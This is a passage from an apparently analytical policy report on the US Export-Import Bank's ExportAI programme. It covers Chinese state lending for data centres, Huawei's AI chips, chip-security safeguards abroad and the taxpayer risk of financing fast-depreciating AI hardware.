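The bank also commits large sums to energy. Cai lists $2 billion in insurance for liquefied natural gas exports to Egypt and a credit agreement for a nuclear plant in Poland. The bank has also moved ahead with a $4.7 billion loan for an energy project in Mozambique that had stalled for four years.

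The energy and minerals projects so far leave plenty of room for AI. After Project Vault, the bank could approve $15 billion a year for six years before using up its remaining capacity, even if no borrower repaid anything. It is likely to run short of staff time sooner. If Jovanovic filled the spare capacity with energy and minerals projects, each AI loan would displace another project, and the bank would have to ask which use of the money adds more.

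#### Would a bigger programme work as well?

Matray, Müller and Xu (2026) argue in *Can Export Promotion Help Close the Trade Gap?* that expanding export promotion could meaningfully help American exporters. They are more cautious in their longer study, warning that the results do not show what a much larger bank would achieve and that each extra dollar might have less effect.

From 2007 to 2010, computers and electronics ranked in the bottom third of the industries the bank supported, measured by its financing relative to exports. The studies of the lapse therefore contain little direct evidence about the industry ExportAI is meant to help.

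### The data that would settle it

The bank already publishes its approved deals, with the exporter, the buyer, the value and the date. Researchers would also need to know about the deals that failed. For ExportAI, the most useful records would be:

- every application, including those that the bank refused or the applicant withdrew
- other loan offers the buyer received, with the interest rate and the share of the price they covered
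- what each buyer did next, such as placing a smaller order, renting computing power or choosing a Chinese supplier
- any delay caused by chip supply, electricity or export licences

Researchers could compare buyers on either side of the bank's credit cut-off. Buyers graded 8 can qualify and buyers graded 9 generally can't, though the companies may be otherwise similar. If most buyers graded 8 buy American servers and most graded 9 don't, the guarantee probably caused the extra sales.

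ExportAI may produce only a few dozen large deals in its first years, compared with the thousands of orders in the Boeing study. A statistical test on so few deals could easily miss a real effect, so the loan offers in each buyer's file may be the best evidence available for big data centres.

A proper experiment would be more feasible with smaller exporters. The bank could use the Swedish idea and choose by lottery which eligible AI companies its staff contact first about insurance and working capital guarantees. If the companies contacted early went on to export more than the others, the early contact would be the likely cause, unless the difference arose by chance.

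## Does China win AI customers through state credit?

Supporters of ExportAI worry more that foreign buyers will get data centres from China than that they will go without. Chinese suppliers might win those buyers with cheap state loans, cheap equipment, or AI models that are free to download. American export credit directly counters only the loans. Chinese state loans have helped Huawei and ZTE sell data centres and telecoms networks to poorer governments, but there is much less evidence of such loans for AI chips.

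### How much China lends

EXIM estimates that Italy provided $26 billion of medium- and long-term export credit in 2025, China $24 billion, France $20 billion and the United States $5 billion. These totals have little to do with AI. Cruise ships drove most of Italy's increase over 2024, and a nuclear project drove most of France's. China lent mainly for infrastructure, transport and energy, including railways in Egypt, Vietnam, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan.

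The Chinese figure is also rough. China has two export credit agencies, the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank) and the insurer Sinosure, and neither answered EXIM's request for data. EXIM compiled the total from news reports and commercial databases. It left out loans it could identify as cheap enough to count as aid, which matters a good deal for data centres. It also left out lending by other state-owned banks and companies, and it counts support for Chinese investment abroad separately. That support came to about $24 billion in 2025, about the same as the export credit.

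AidData, a research lab at the university William & Mary in Virginia, has a broader and much larger count. Its *Chasing China* (2025) covers $2.2 trillion of loans and grants from 1,193 Chinese official lenders and donors over 24 years, or about $92 billion a year. The total includes money for rich countries and every kind of project, so it is a guide to how much China can lend rather than how much it lends for technology.

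Cheap loans to poorer governments have become scarcer. Chinese export credit peaked at about $39 billion in 2018. *Peer-to-Peer Lending* (Ray, Morro and colleagues, 2025) counted only 20 new loans, worth $6.1 billion, from China's two development lenders to governments and government-guaranteed borrowers in 2024. Chinese lending to Africa fell to $2.1 billion that year, more than 90% below its 2016 peak, according to Semafor's *China pulls back on funding African projects*. Angola took nearly 70% of it, leaving roughly $600 million for the rest of the continent.

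Large Chinese companies may have filled some of the gap. EXIM found about 50 cross-border deals a year by such companies from 2019 to 2025 in AI, telecoms and the other fields that Congress listed in 2019. The number of deals more than doubled in 2019. The companies used their own money or borrowed from state banks. Most are state-owned, though EXIM also counted Huawei, which is private. A count of deals can't show whether the companies won the deals because of cheap finance.

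### Loans for data centres and telecoms networks

The clearest evidence comes from individual loans. In 2019 Kenya's government borrowed 1.225 billion yuan (about $185 million in 2023 dollars) from China Eximbank for a national data centre and related systems at Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi. Kenya had to spend the loan on a contract with Huawei, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan*. A similar loan paid ZTE to build a national data centre in Bangladesh, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 945,551,000 government concessional loan*.

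| Borrower and project | Year | Loan (yuan) | Interest rate | Repayment period | Years before repayment starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, fibre network | 2012 | 460 million | 2% | 20.5 years | 6.5 |
| Mozambique, data centre | 2012 | 230 million | Unknown | 20 years | 7 |
| Bangladesh, data centre | 2016 | 946 million | 2% | 20 years | 5 |
| Kenya, Konza data centre | 2019 | 1,225 million | 2% | 19.5 years | 7 |

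AidData later found a slightly lower final value for Kenya's fibre loan, and it could not establish the interest rate on Mozambique's loan. It also found that a 2015 loan in Zambia covered the entire $65.5 million price of a Huawei contract, whereas a buyer with American export credit has to pay at least 15% in cash. Senegal reportedly borrowed $148 million for a data centre in 2021, but AidData had to assume the terms.

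The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, studied Huawei's data projects for foreign governments and found a Chinese lender behind nearly every one whose financing it could trace, according to the South China Morning Post's *African nations continue to put trust in Huawei for data management*. It is less clear whether the loans helped Huawei beat rival offers. Kenya signed its contract with Huawei in June 2017, almost two years before it signed the loan, and Zambia also signed its contract before its loan. Both governments may have chosen Huawei because they expected Chinese financing to follow. It is equally possible that they had no other serious bidder, in which case the loans made the purchases possible and no American company lost a sale.

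The loans in the table paid for ordinary government computing and networks, not AI chips, but they could still help Huawei sell AI later. Chinese suppliers start by supplying hardware that a government needs, then take control of the software and AI platforms it uses every day, according to the University of Virginia's *Digital Infrastructure as a PRC Strategic Resource* (2026). Uzbekistan seems to fit this pattern. Its government cloud runs on Huawei technology, and Huawei has since announced an AI data-centre strategy for the country. However, KrASIA's *Huawei and ZTE take AI to Belt and Road* attributes the appeal of Chinese suppliers there to their low costs, not their credit.

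### What it would cost to match a 2% loan

Suppose China offered the Indonesian telecoms company from the earlier example the same terms it offered Bangladesh. The company would borrow $170 million at 2%, pay only interest for five years, then repay the loan in 15 equal yearly instalments. The table compares this loan with the American guarantee, using the company's own 10% borrowing rate to work out what its future payments are worth today.

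| | American guarantee | Chinese loan on Bangladesh's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 6% | 2% |
| Repayment period | 10 years | 20 years |
| Fee at the start | $13.6 million | None assumed |
| Value today of everything the company pays on the loan | $157 million | $77 million |

The American seller would have to cut its price from $200 million to about $114 million to make up the difference, with the $30 million down payment added to both, and few companies could do that. The true gap is probably smaller, because a buyer that has to spend its loan with Huawei can't shop around, so Huawei can charge more. China Eximbank made the loans in the table to governments, so a private telecoms company would probably need its government to borrow on its behalf.

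The Export-Import Bank could not match these terms for long. If the US government borrows at 4%, lending $170 million at 2% over 20 years costs the government about $33 million in present value, even if the buyer repays in full. That is more than the $20 million Congress gave the bank to cover all such shortfalls in fiscal 2026. The $200 million the bank has requested for fiscal 2027 would cover the shortfall on six of these loans.

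Credit from a Chinese company would be easier to beat than credit from the Chinese state. Huawei has used bank credit in the past to let customers pay later. In 2026 it borrowed 15 billion yuan (roughly $2 billion) from six Chinese banks for seven years, partly to cover its soaring spending on chips for AI projects, according to a Hong Kong financial news report, 信報財經新聞's *華為傳獲中資銀行150億人民幣離岸貸款* (2026). But a supplier that has to repay its lenders within seven years can't comfortably wait 20 years for a customer's money, and the Export-Import Bank's loans can run for up to 15 years.

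### The 2026 talks on the OECD Arrangement

China is outside the OECD Arrangement, so it can offer 2% loans without breaking the agreement. The Arrangement's 11 participants began new talks this year on loosening or updating their own limits, only three years after the last revision. They meet in person three times a year and keep the agenda secret, according to Global Trade Review's *Rearranging export finance* (2026). In May, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors called reform "essential" to help their exporters compete with countries outside the OECD.

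AI does not seem to be a priority. The G7's May statement singled out only one field, critical minerals, which appears to have the broadest support. The heads of the seven countries' export credit agencies met in Washington in April and agreed to work together on the revision. They discussed AI only as a possible area for more cooperation, according to their communiqué, *Heads of G7 Export Credit Agencies* (2026). They also said they might need to address problems with tied aid, meaning cheap loans or grants that require the recipient to buy from the country providing the money. Kenya's Konza loan works in much the same way.

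A new agreement could let the Export-Import Bank offer longer or cheaper loans, but it could not make China offer less. It would also let Italy and France, which already provide far more export credit than the United States, offer better terms. American exporters could then face stronger competition from allies and still be unable to match a Chinese 2% loan.

### Can Huawei supply the chips?

Huawei is the Chinese company most likely to replace Nvidia as a supplier of AI chips, but most of its foreign AI chip business is still prospective. Its next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, and its chips still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. In June it was also considering Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend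 AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026).

Malaysia is the most advanced case. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government is considering Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a $494 million national AI project, despite an American warning about them. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) adds that the number of chips was unclear and that Malaysia had not announced a supplier. In 2025, a Malaysian official announced a plan to use 3,000 Huawei chips and then withdrew the statement.

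Production has probably held Huawei back more than finance, since a Chinese loan can't win an order for a huge data centre if Huawei can't deliver the chips. Until mid-2025 the company kept even its older Ascend 910B chips for customers in China, who had lost access to the best American ones. When it began offering the 910B abroad, it still reserved the newer 910C for the Chinese market. Malaysia's interest in the 910C a year later suggests that Huawei now has more chips to spare, or that it wants foreign customers badly enough to accept shortages at home.

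Although China is far behind the United States in large deployments, IFP thinks it could compete in less developed markets by bundling a modest number of chips with other technology. An order of a few hundred chips for a ministry would hardly strain Huawei's production, and the ministry may already have a Huawei network and data centre.

### Models that cost nothing to download

Chinese AI models have spread much more easily than Chinese chips. Companies abroad can run open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers on American computers. The best of these models are only some months behind the leading American ones. Many buyers won't notice the difference when using them to answer citizens' questions or sort documents.

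Good figures on foreign use of Chinese AI are scarce. The America First Policy Institute says that more than 40% of African smartphone users now have a Chinese AI model as their default, because Transsion builds them into its phones. That figure is probably too high, since Transsion added the models only in 2025 and many people with older phones may not have them. It also doesn't measure use, because many people never open the assistant that came with their phone. Still, the example shows how a Chinese company can reach millions of people in Africa without lending anyone money.

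Export credit is a poor way to compete with a free model. Suppose a ministry could pay an American company $10 million a year for an AI service, or run a Chinese model on rented servers for $4 million (both figures are made up). If American credit let the ministry defer each payment by a year at 6% interest instead of 10%, it would save at most $400,000 a year, and the Chinese option would still be $5.6 million cheaper.

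Even a free model needs chips and electricity to run, and credit can finance the computers. But the buyer can then put a Chinese model on its American servers. A full-stack package is meant to prevent this, and it may work for a customer who wants one company to handle everything. The customer can still replace the model later at little expense, unless it has built its software around features that only the American model offers. American developers are more likely to keep that customer with support, security and a better product than with a ten-year loan.

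China also promotes its AI through diplomacy. More than 10% of Chinese embassy announcements in 2025 were about AI cooperation, up from 2% in 2022, according to a study that the America First Policy Institute cites. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road* (2026) describes the Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of China's Belt and Road programme, as a central channel for this cooperation in poorer countries. Meetings and training cost far less than data centres, so the fall in Chinese lending is not a reliable sign that China is losing interest.

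### American companies abroad

According to IFP, American companies make more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States and directly operated more than a quarter of those data centres as of 2025. They built this lead before ExportAI existed. But the investment share measures dollars, so a few huge projects in rich countries can make it high even if nobody has built anything in dozens of poorer countries. The share is therefore weak evidence that American companies are ahead in Nigeria or Bangladesh.

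Microsoft and G42's planned $1 billion data centre in Kenya will not go ahead. President William Ruto's remarks confirmed this in May 2026, according to *China’s Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* (Akwagyiram, 2026). Huawei finished the first phase of the much smaller Konza data centre there in 2020. Akwagyiram thinks suppliers from outside China face extra difficulties in Africa because they have to worry about profits and elections.

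China's lending alone does not explain why it won in Kenya, because a cheaper loan would not have produced the customers that the American project reportedly lacked. China's Konza loan also had problems. According to AidData, Kenya had drawn only about half of it by mid-2022, three years after signing, and the loan later became part of a debt restructuring.

### Why buyers avoid depending on either country

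IFP names Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria among the "swing states" that have strong reasons to hedge between Washington and Beijing. If a country relies on one supplier, that supplier can raise prices, and the supplier's government can apply pressure. Many governments also want to keep sensitive data at home and under their own laws. Malaysia designed its national AI project to do this, but it is still considering Huawei chips.

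Buyers of American technology run the risk that Washington will change the rules after a sale. An Indonesian company that bought American servers in October 2026 may have found in November that it needed an American licence to buy more. A country that fears this might keep a Chinese supplier in reserve even if it prefers Nvidia.

American sanctions can still disrupt projects that a country buys from China. ZTE had built Bangladesh's data centre by 2017, but sanctions on the company delayed the opening, and the project was not officially complete until November 2019. Buying from China also has its own risks. EXIM reports that China Eximbank puts confidentiality clauses in its loans to governments, which makes it harder for citizens to learn what their country owes. Chinese models also often refuse to discuss subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

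A cautious government may therefore mix suppliers. It could buy American servers, put them in a local company's data centre and run a Chinese model on them, while keeping its older Huawei network. American credit could win the server contract, but it would not produce the lasting loyalty that supporters hope for. Tying the loan to a complete American package might even deter the buyer. IFP suggests giving customers tools to test AI models themselves, so that they don't have to rely on the seller's claims about an American model.

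### Where credit could decide a sale

Credit could decide a sale when the buyer lacks only affordable credit, as may be true of some governments and telecoms companies in countries such as Indonesia and Nigeria. Huawei also has to be able to deliver what it offers, or the buyer has no real Chinese alternative.

The result then depends on what China offers. An American bid on the bank's normal terms would probably lose to a 2% loan over 20 years unless the American equipment were far better, but it could beat Huawei equipment sold with no long-term credit. In the Indonesian example, the guarantee is worth about $12.6 million to the buyer in today's money after the fee, or 6% of the $200 million price. That could win the sale for the American company if Huawei offered equally good equipment for 3% less and wanted payment on delivery, but it would not be enough if Huawei were 20% cheaper.

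The guarantee would be worth more to a company whose local banks refused to lend. As cheap Chinese loans become rarer, more of the bank's potential customers may be unable to get a long-term loan from either local banks or China. For these companies, the main alternative to the American offer may be not building the data centre, rather than accepting a Chinese offer.

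## Which projects are being backed, and are the chips secure abroad?

By early December 2026, EXIM had not announced any loans, guarantees or insurance policies under ExportAI. The closest precedent is its guarantee for a national data centre in Côte d'Ivoire, which the board approved nine months before ExportAI existed. The other publicly known AI deals are company plans, talks and agreements between governments.

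EXIM's web page for the initiative lists eligible technologies but no transactions. This isn't yet a sign of failure, because the Commerce Department designated the first packages on 16 November and no exporter could have used the easier terms before then. EXIM might also not issue a press release for a small deal that needed only staff approval.

The Next Web reported that when the initiative launched in May, the administration had not said which countries would come first or how much money would go to the first deals. The outlet suggested that OpenAI's $235 million applied-AI lab in Singapore was the kind of presence abroad the programme was meant to support. But a company's own lab is not a sale to a foreign buyer, so it's hard to see what the bank would finance there.

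### From talks to approved money

Talks do not commit anyone to a deal. A memorandum of understanding records that two parties intend to work together, usually without obliging either to spend anything. In a letter of interest, the bank tells an applicant that it is willing to consider financing a particular sale. The bank commits to the financing only when its board or staff approve the deal.

The bank's announcements can make these stages hard to tell apart. In March 2026 EXIM (2026) said its loans were "unlocking nearly $30 billion" of deals in the Indo-Pacific, none of them for AI. It called the deals "potential transactions", and the four it described add up to $28.75 billion. That sum includes the full $14 billion value of a gas export project and $4.2 billion in letters of interest for nuclear fuel. A similar announcement about AI could lead readers to think the bank was lending billions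 before it had approved anything.

| Date | Deal | Stage | Does it cover AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Microsoft and G42 data centre, Kenya | Company plan, since dropped | Yes |
| May 2025 | Data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Government agreements | Yes |
| August 2025 | National data centre, Côte d'Ivoire | Bank guarantee of $66 million approved | Not mentioned |
| July 2026 | Saudi Public Investment Fund and the bank | Memorandum worth up to $15 billion | Not mentioned in the published summary |
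| November 2026 | Advanced chips for Qatar | Government agreement | Yes |
| December 2026 | Data centres in El Salvador and Turkey | Possible support, not approved | Probably |

### The data centre in Côte d'Ivoire

The board approved the Ivorian guarantee on 21 August 2025, according to EXIM's *Export-Import Bank of the United States Board of Directors Approves* (2025). Cybastion, which EXIM classes as a small business, will supply the equipment. The data centre was the first the bank had supported in sub-Saharan Africa. On the same day the board approved a guarantee almost seven times as large, covering locomotive kits for Kazakhstan's railway. EXIM estimated that the two deals together would support about 1,300 American jobs but did not give a separate figure for the data centre.

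EXIM gave Cybastion a "deal of the year" award in May 2026 (EXIM, 2026). The data centre, still unfinished at the time, will be the hub for the Ivorian government's digital systems, and Cybastion is working with the country's digital ministry. EXIM did not mention AI in either announcement. The project counts as an AI export only loosely, because ExportAI's list now includes ordinary data-centre equipment such as servers and cooling systems.

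EXIM says the guarantee displaced Chinese competition and was "instrumental" to the deal. It names no Chinese bidder, and the China and Transformational Exports Program did not require Cybastion to prove there was one. Still, a small exporter selling to an African government might well have lost the sale without a guarantee, so the case that the guarantee was needed is stronger here than it would be for a large cloud company.

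The Ivorian project was also the only data centre among the bank approvals from Trump's second term that the Congressional Research Service cited as examples in August 2026. The others were for rail, minerals and energy.

### Saudi Arabia, El Salvador and Turkey

In July 2026 the bank signed a memorandum worth up to $15 billion with the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Saudi Arabia's PIF and US Exim bank sign MOU*, summarised the agreement without tying it to AI. PIF could still use the financing for AI. It set up Humain, a Saudi company that builds AI data centres, in 2025, and Saudi banks can't supply all the debt that the country's data centres need. But the bank expects to approve only $15 billion across all industries and countries in fiscal 2027, so the memorandum's figure is best read as an upper limit, far above what PIF is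 likely to borrow soon. None of it should be counted as AI lending until PIF applies for financing for a particular purchase.

A December 2026 account described possible support for data centres in Turkey and in El Salvador, where Dell and Nvidia would lead the project. This support is still far from being a loan, and the bank may not be the only lender involved. DFC is also interested in El Salvador. Urías (2026), in *La Corporación Financiera de Desarrollo Internacional de EE.UU. apunta a El Salvador*, reported that DFC's chief executive, Ben Black, visited in the summer and called the country a priority for infrastructure and technology projects. Black had told a House committee in July that DFC was looking at more than 340 possible deals worth $78 billion across all sectors.

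DFC's interest in data centres predates ExportAI. Conor Coleman, its head of investments, said in December 2025 that the agency aimed to invest in AI data centres, focusing on Latin America as well as rich countries such as Canada and Australia, according to Bloomberg's *US DFC Targets AI, Minerals in Expansion* (2025). DFC can buy a stake in a project, which the bank's ordinary export products don't allow. DFC could therefore invest in a data centre while the bank guarantees the loan for its American servers.

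### Are these the right markets?

IFP's shortlist of contested markets covers only countries with more than 50 million people. That excludes Côte d'Ivoire (roughly 30 million), El Salvador (about 6 million) and Saudi Arabia, which is also in the Gulf, where IFP advises against subsidies. Turkey is big enough, but IFP would also consider how much technological influence China has there.

IFP also says small developing countries matter as future customers and as places where a Chinese competitor could get established. El Salvador fits that description. It switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in 2018, and China later paid for its new national library. Turkey is a NATO member whose telecoms companies have bought from Huawei for years. Both countries are plausible places to compete with China, though none of this shows that a Chinese company is bidding for either data centre.

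Evidence of demand is harder to find. Black praised El Salvador's plan to become a leading destination for technology investment, but that ambition does not show that a data centre there would have customers. A large one would probably have to sell to other countries, which might make it a sound business but would do little to get Salvadorans using American AI. The Ivorian centre has a clearer purpose because the government already has records and services to put in it.

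A lender can calculate how much capacity a data centre must sell to repay its loan. Suppose the $170 million guaranteed loan from the earlier example pays for a data centre that would earn $60 million a year if full and costs $15 million a year to run however many customers it has (both figures are made up). In the first year the company owes $17 million of principal and $10.2 million of interest. Including running costs, it needs $42.2 million of revenue, so it has to sell about 70% of its capacity. If it sells 40%, it has $9 million left after running costs to make a $27.2 million loan payment.

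Signed contracts for most of a data centre's capacity would be much better evidence that it will have customers than a forecast of national AI demand. The bank could also finance the data centre in stages, lending for the second hall only after customers had filled most of the first.

#### What went wrong in Kenya

Microsoft and G42's cancelled project in Kenya reportedly lacked customers, but power would have been a problem too. At full capacity, the 1-gigawatt data centre would have drawn power equal to well over a third of Kenya's peak demand, which is a little over 2 gigawatts. The planned $1 billion could have paid only for a first phase, because a gigawatt of AI computing costs tens of billions of dollars.

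The Ivorian project is far smaller. If the guaranteed loan covers the usual 85% of the contract, the contract is worth about $78 million. A centre of that size probably needs a few megawatts, which a national grid can supply far more easily. El Salvador's peak demand is little more than 1 gigawatt, so a project there on the Kenyan scale would require nearly doubling the country's power supply. Turkey's grid is dozens of times larger than El Salvador's, so power should be less of an obstacle there.

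A power shortage is worse for a data centre than for most borrowers because its equipment ages quickly. If servers with a five-year useful life spend the first year waiting for a grid connection, the buyer loses a fifth of that life but still owes the full loan. The bank could require a firm electricity contract before the servers ship.

### What a seller gives up with the chips

Security matters most for advanced AI chips, which China cannot freely buy. Once a foreign company owns the chips, someone can move them to China, perhaps through a chain of resellers, or a Chinese company can use them over the internet while they stay abroad. The first is already happening. Shortly before Trump's press conference in November 2026, it emerged that restricted Nvidia processors had reached China, according to *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* (Rainey, 2026).

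An American cloud company keeps more control over its chips because it rents them out instead of selling them. IFP notes that it can also keep basic records of how customers use its computers. If thousands of chips work on one job for weeks, the customer could be training a large model, and the provider might want to ask about it.

| Arrangement | Who could move the chips? | Who can cut off a user? | Use for the bank's credit |
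|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company buys and runs the servers | Foreign owner | Foreign owner | High |
| Foreign company buys the servers and hires an American operator | Foreign owner | American operator, while its contract lasts | High |
| American cloud company owns a data centre in the country | American company | American company | Low if the company can borrow cheaply |
| Customer rents from an American company's data centre elsewhere | American company | American company | Mostly insurance against non-payment |

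Under the second arrangement, which gets less attention than it deserves, the Indonesian telecoms company could borrow with the bank's guarantee, own the servers and pay an American operator to run them and check the users. Indonesia's government could then say that an Indonesian company owned the data centre. But the owner could dismiss the operator, so the loan agreement would have to require an approved replacement.

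American control has limits too. A cloud company earns money from each customer it accepts, which gives it a reason not to check customers carefully. A Chinese firm can also conceal its identity by using a company registered in another country. Nor does American ownership protect a data centre from physical attack. Data centres are costly to hide, and an attacker can shut one down by disabling its transformers, generators or cooling, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The frontier data centres that Trump's May 2025 agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would create face this risk. Renting from a data centre in a safer country would avoid it, but many governments want their data stored at home.

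The main concern with the Ivorian centre is who can get into the government's records. Chip smuggling is probably a minor risk there, because EXIM has described no advanced AI chips in the centre.

### Proposed safeguards

IFP wants Commerce to set baseline security rules for packages that give foreign countries direct access to large amounts of advanced computing power. Its suggestions include customer checks, cybersecurity requirements and measures against chip smuggling.

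Customer checks are meant to stop a banned company from renting the chips under another name. The operator would have to find out who owns each large customer and what it plans to do with the chips, and keep checking after the contract begins. Cybersecurity rules protect the data centre from intruders, who could steal an AI model or use the computers without touching the hardware.

Anti-smuggling checks can be fairly simple at a single site. If half of the Indonesian company's $200 million order is AI servers at $400,000 each, an inspector has 250 machines to find and could compare their serial numbers with the shipping records. Checking the same number of machines spread across hundreds of ministries and hospitals would be much harder. IFP limits its proposal to "substantial" amounts of computing power, which spares small customers the expense, but the small packages it also recommends could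 add up to many uninspected chips.

IFP argues that clear rules at the start would also protect sellers from unexpected costs if export controls changed later. Since November 2026, for example, American exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to many buyers in Indonesia. A seller that had already investigated its customer and agreed to inspections would have much of the evidence ready for a licence application.

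Long-term credit could make these rules easier to enforce, because a borrower deals with its lender for years, whereas a company that pays cash can ignore the seller once the servers arrive. The loan agreement could require the servers to stay at a named address and let the lender demand early repayment if they disappeared. EXIM's public description of ExportAI includes no such terms. If the lender demanded early repayment and the borrower couldn't pay, EXIM would have to honour its guarantee, so the government would be punishing the borrower partly at its own expense. Refusing further loans, spare parts and software support might work better.

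### Do strict rules help China?

The usual reply is that a buyer who can't get American chips on reasonable terms will go to China. Lexington Institute's *Next Stop in the President’s AI Buildout* accepts that large numbers of chips could reach China. But it warns that undue limits on friendly countries would lead them to buy inferior Chinese chips and encourage China to develop better ones faster. When Trump signed the order behind the exports programme in July 2025, he said the Biden administration's limits had driven "even our friends into the arms of China" (Axios, *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers*, 2025).

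The AI Diffusion Rule, which Trump cited as an example, is poor evidence that US restrictions push buyers toward Huawei, because the government never enforced it. The rule may have made buyers nervous, but it didn't deny them chips. The argument also depends on whether Huawei can fill the order, so Washington can ask more of a country that wants tens of thousands of advanced chips than of a ministry that needs a few hundred.

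A yearly inspection burdens a project far less than a licence that may never arrive, which can stop it. The Lexington Institute mainly objects to limits on supply, and the clear guidelines it asks for would suit IFP. The two positions are compatible if Washington approves sales to friendly countries quickly and then checks where the chips go. Buyers might still resent the checks, and IFP warns that many countries may see American offers of long-term partnership as coercive.

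### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, four days after Commerce designated its first 33 export packages, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. He told reporters that companies could still build there, but did not say which would pay the tax, how much or when. He said he had not yet told his officials.

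Trump's example was a company that wants to build in Finland. He didn't name it, but Stan (2026) noted in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* that Google had announced in September a €13 billion investment in four Finnish sites. Trump also said the United States would join a new AI accelerator with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis", adding, "We're keeping it in this country."

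The White House repeated the data-centre remarks in its summary of the press conference, but none of its releases that day set out a policy, Stan reported. No public sign of an order or a tax proposal had emerged by early December. A new tax would normally need approval from Congress, but the administration could act alone through export controls, for example by ending the licence exemption for American companies in countries such as Indonesia.

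Trump said he was acting "because China will take all of them", according to Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He may fear that China will gain control of data centres abroad or draw the industry away from the United States, but his meaning isn't clear. If American companies stopped building abroad, though, Chinese companies would face less competition there. Trump also had a domestic aim, since he was urging American communities to accept data centres and make the developers pay for the privilege.

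Taken literally, the threat does not conflict with most ExportAI lending. The bank lends so that foreign companies can buy American goods, while Trump threatened to tax American companies that build abroad. The Indonesian telecoms company could still borrow for its own data centre. However, the tax would fall on American-run cloud services, which give Washington the most control over the chips, and not on outright sales of the same chips. It would also discourage companies from offering cloud services as part of a designated package.

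Trump has changed his position on chip exports before. In November 2025, just over three months after he ordered officials to promote AI exports, he said Nvidia's most advanced chips would be reserved for American companies and kept out of other countries, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says China, Other Countries Can’t Have Nvidia’s Top AI Chips*. A year later his administration agreed to let Qatar buy advanced chips. A foreign company considering a ten-year loan can't be sure it will be able to get replacement chips in year four, and a guarantee from the bank doesn't ensure that it will.

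The project in El Salvador could show how seriously to take the threat. If Dell and Nvidia only sell equipment to a Salvadoran owner, the deal is an ordinary export that the bank could finance. If either company owns part of the data centre, a government agency could be supporting a project the president has promised to penalise.

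## What taxpayers could lose and what Congress must decide

If the Indonesian telecoms company defaults on its guaranteed loan, taxpayers cover any loss that the Export-Import Bank's fees and reserves do not. Since the early 1990s the bank has taken in more than it has lost, but it built that record largely by financing aircraft and other equipment that keeps its value far longer than AI chips. Congress must decide by 31 December 2026 whether the bank can make new loans.

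### The bank's financial record

From fiscal 1992 to fiscal 2025, the bank sent the Treasury a net $9.8 billion after paying its expenses and setting money aside for losses, according to the Congressional Research Service. That averages about $290 million a year. But from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2025, the money the bank collected did not fully cover its costs.

The bank blames the years when its board had no quorum. This explanation is plausible, since a large loan approved in 2017 would still have been earning interest in 2025. But it becomes less convincing with time, because the board has been able to approve large deals since May 2019.

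The bank expects to collect $532.3 million in fees in fiscal 2027. It would keep $349.7 million for its running costs and for loans whose fees do not cover their expected losses, and send the other $182.6 million to the Treasury. The forecast depends on the bank approving far more business than it does now.

The bank wants $200 million from Congress for those loans. It says it needs the money because lending for critical minerals and the fields covered by the China and Transformational Exports Program, including AI, requires larger reserves than it can fund through customer fees while staying competitive. So the bank expects some of this lending to cost more than the fees bring in.

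On 30 September 2025 the bank held $2.2 billion in reserves, or 6.4% of its exposure. That would cover the total loss of about 13 loans the size of the Indonesian company's, but the reserves have to cover losses across the whole portfolio. If losses exceed the reserves, the US government still has to honour the bank's guarantees. The default rate was 1.023%, up from 0.862% a year earlier. The bank said the rate rose mainly because its portfolio shrank.

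### Two ways to count the cost

Supporters and critics can disagree about whether the bank makes or loses money on the same loans. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires the official method, which values a loan's expected payments using the government's borrowing rate.

Fair-value accounting starts from the same expected payments but discounts them at the higher rate of return that private investors would demand. Investors want a higher return because borrowers tend to default together in bad times, when losses hurt most.

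Suppose the bank lends $100 million for a year. The buyer promises to repay $107 million, but after allowing for defaults the bank expects $105 million on average. If the government borrows at 4%, that $105 million is worth $101 million today, and the loan shows a gain of $1 million. If investors would demand an expected return of 6%, it is worth only $99.1 million, and the loan shows a cost of $0.9 million. (All of these figures are made up.)

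The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares cost estimates for Congress, applied both methods to the bank's six largest programmes in May 2014. It estimated that their lending from 2015 to 2024 would save the government about $14 billion under the official method and cost about $2 billion at fair value. Neither forecast was properly tested, because the bank lost most of its power to lend in 2015. The estimates also predate the China and Transformational Exports Program. They show how much the choice of method can change the estimated cost of a programme, but they can't be used to predict what ExportAI will cost.

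The official method is better for predicting how much cash the government will gain or lose on average, because the government borrows at Treasury rates and doesn't pay the extra return that investors would demand. Fair value is better for deciding whether the fee is a reasonable price for the risk. That matters more for AI, because many data centres could fail at once if demand for computing fell.

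Both methods depend on the same forecast of defaults, and foreign AI data centres have almost no history on which to base it. In the example, if the bank should have expected $103 million instead of $105 million, the official method would also show a loss, of about $1 million.

### Loans that outlast the chips

Because servers lose value so quickly, a borrower can soon owe far more than its equipment would sell for.

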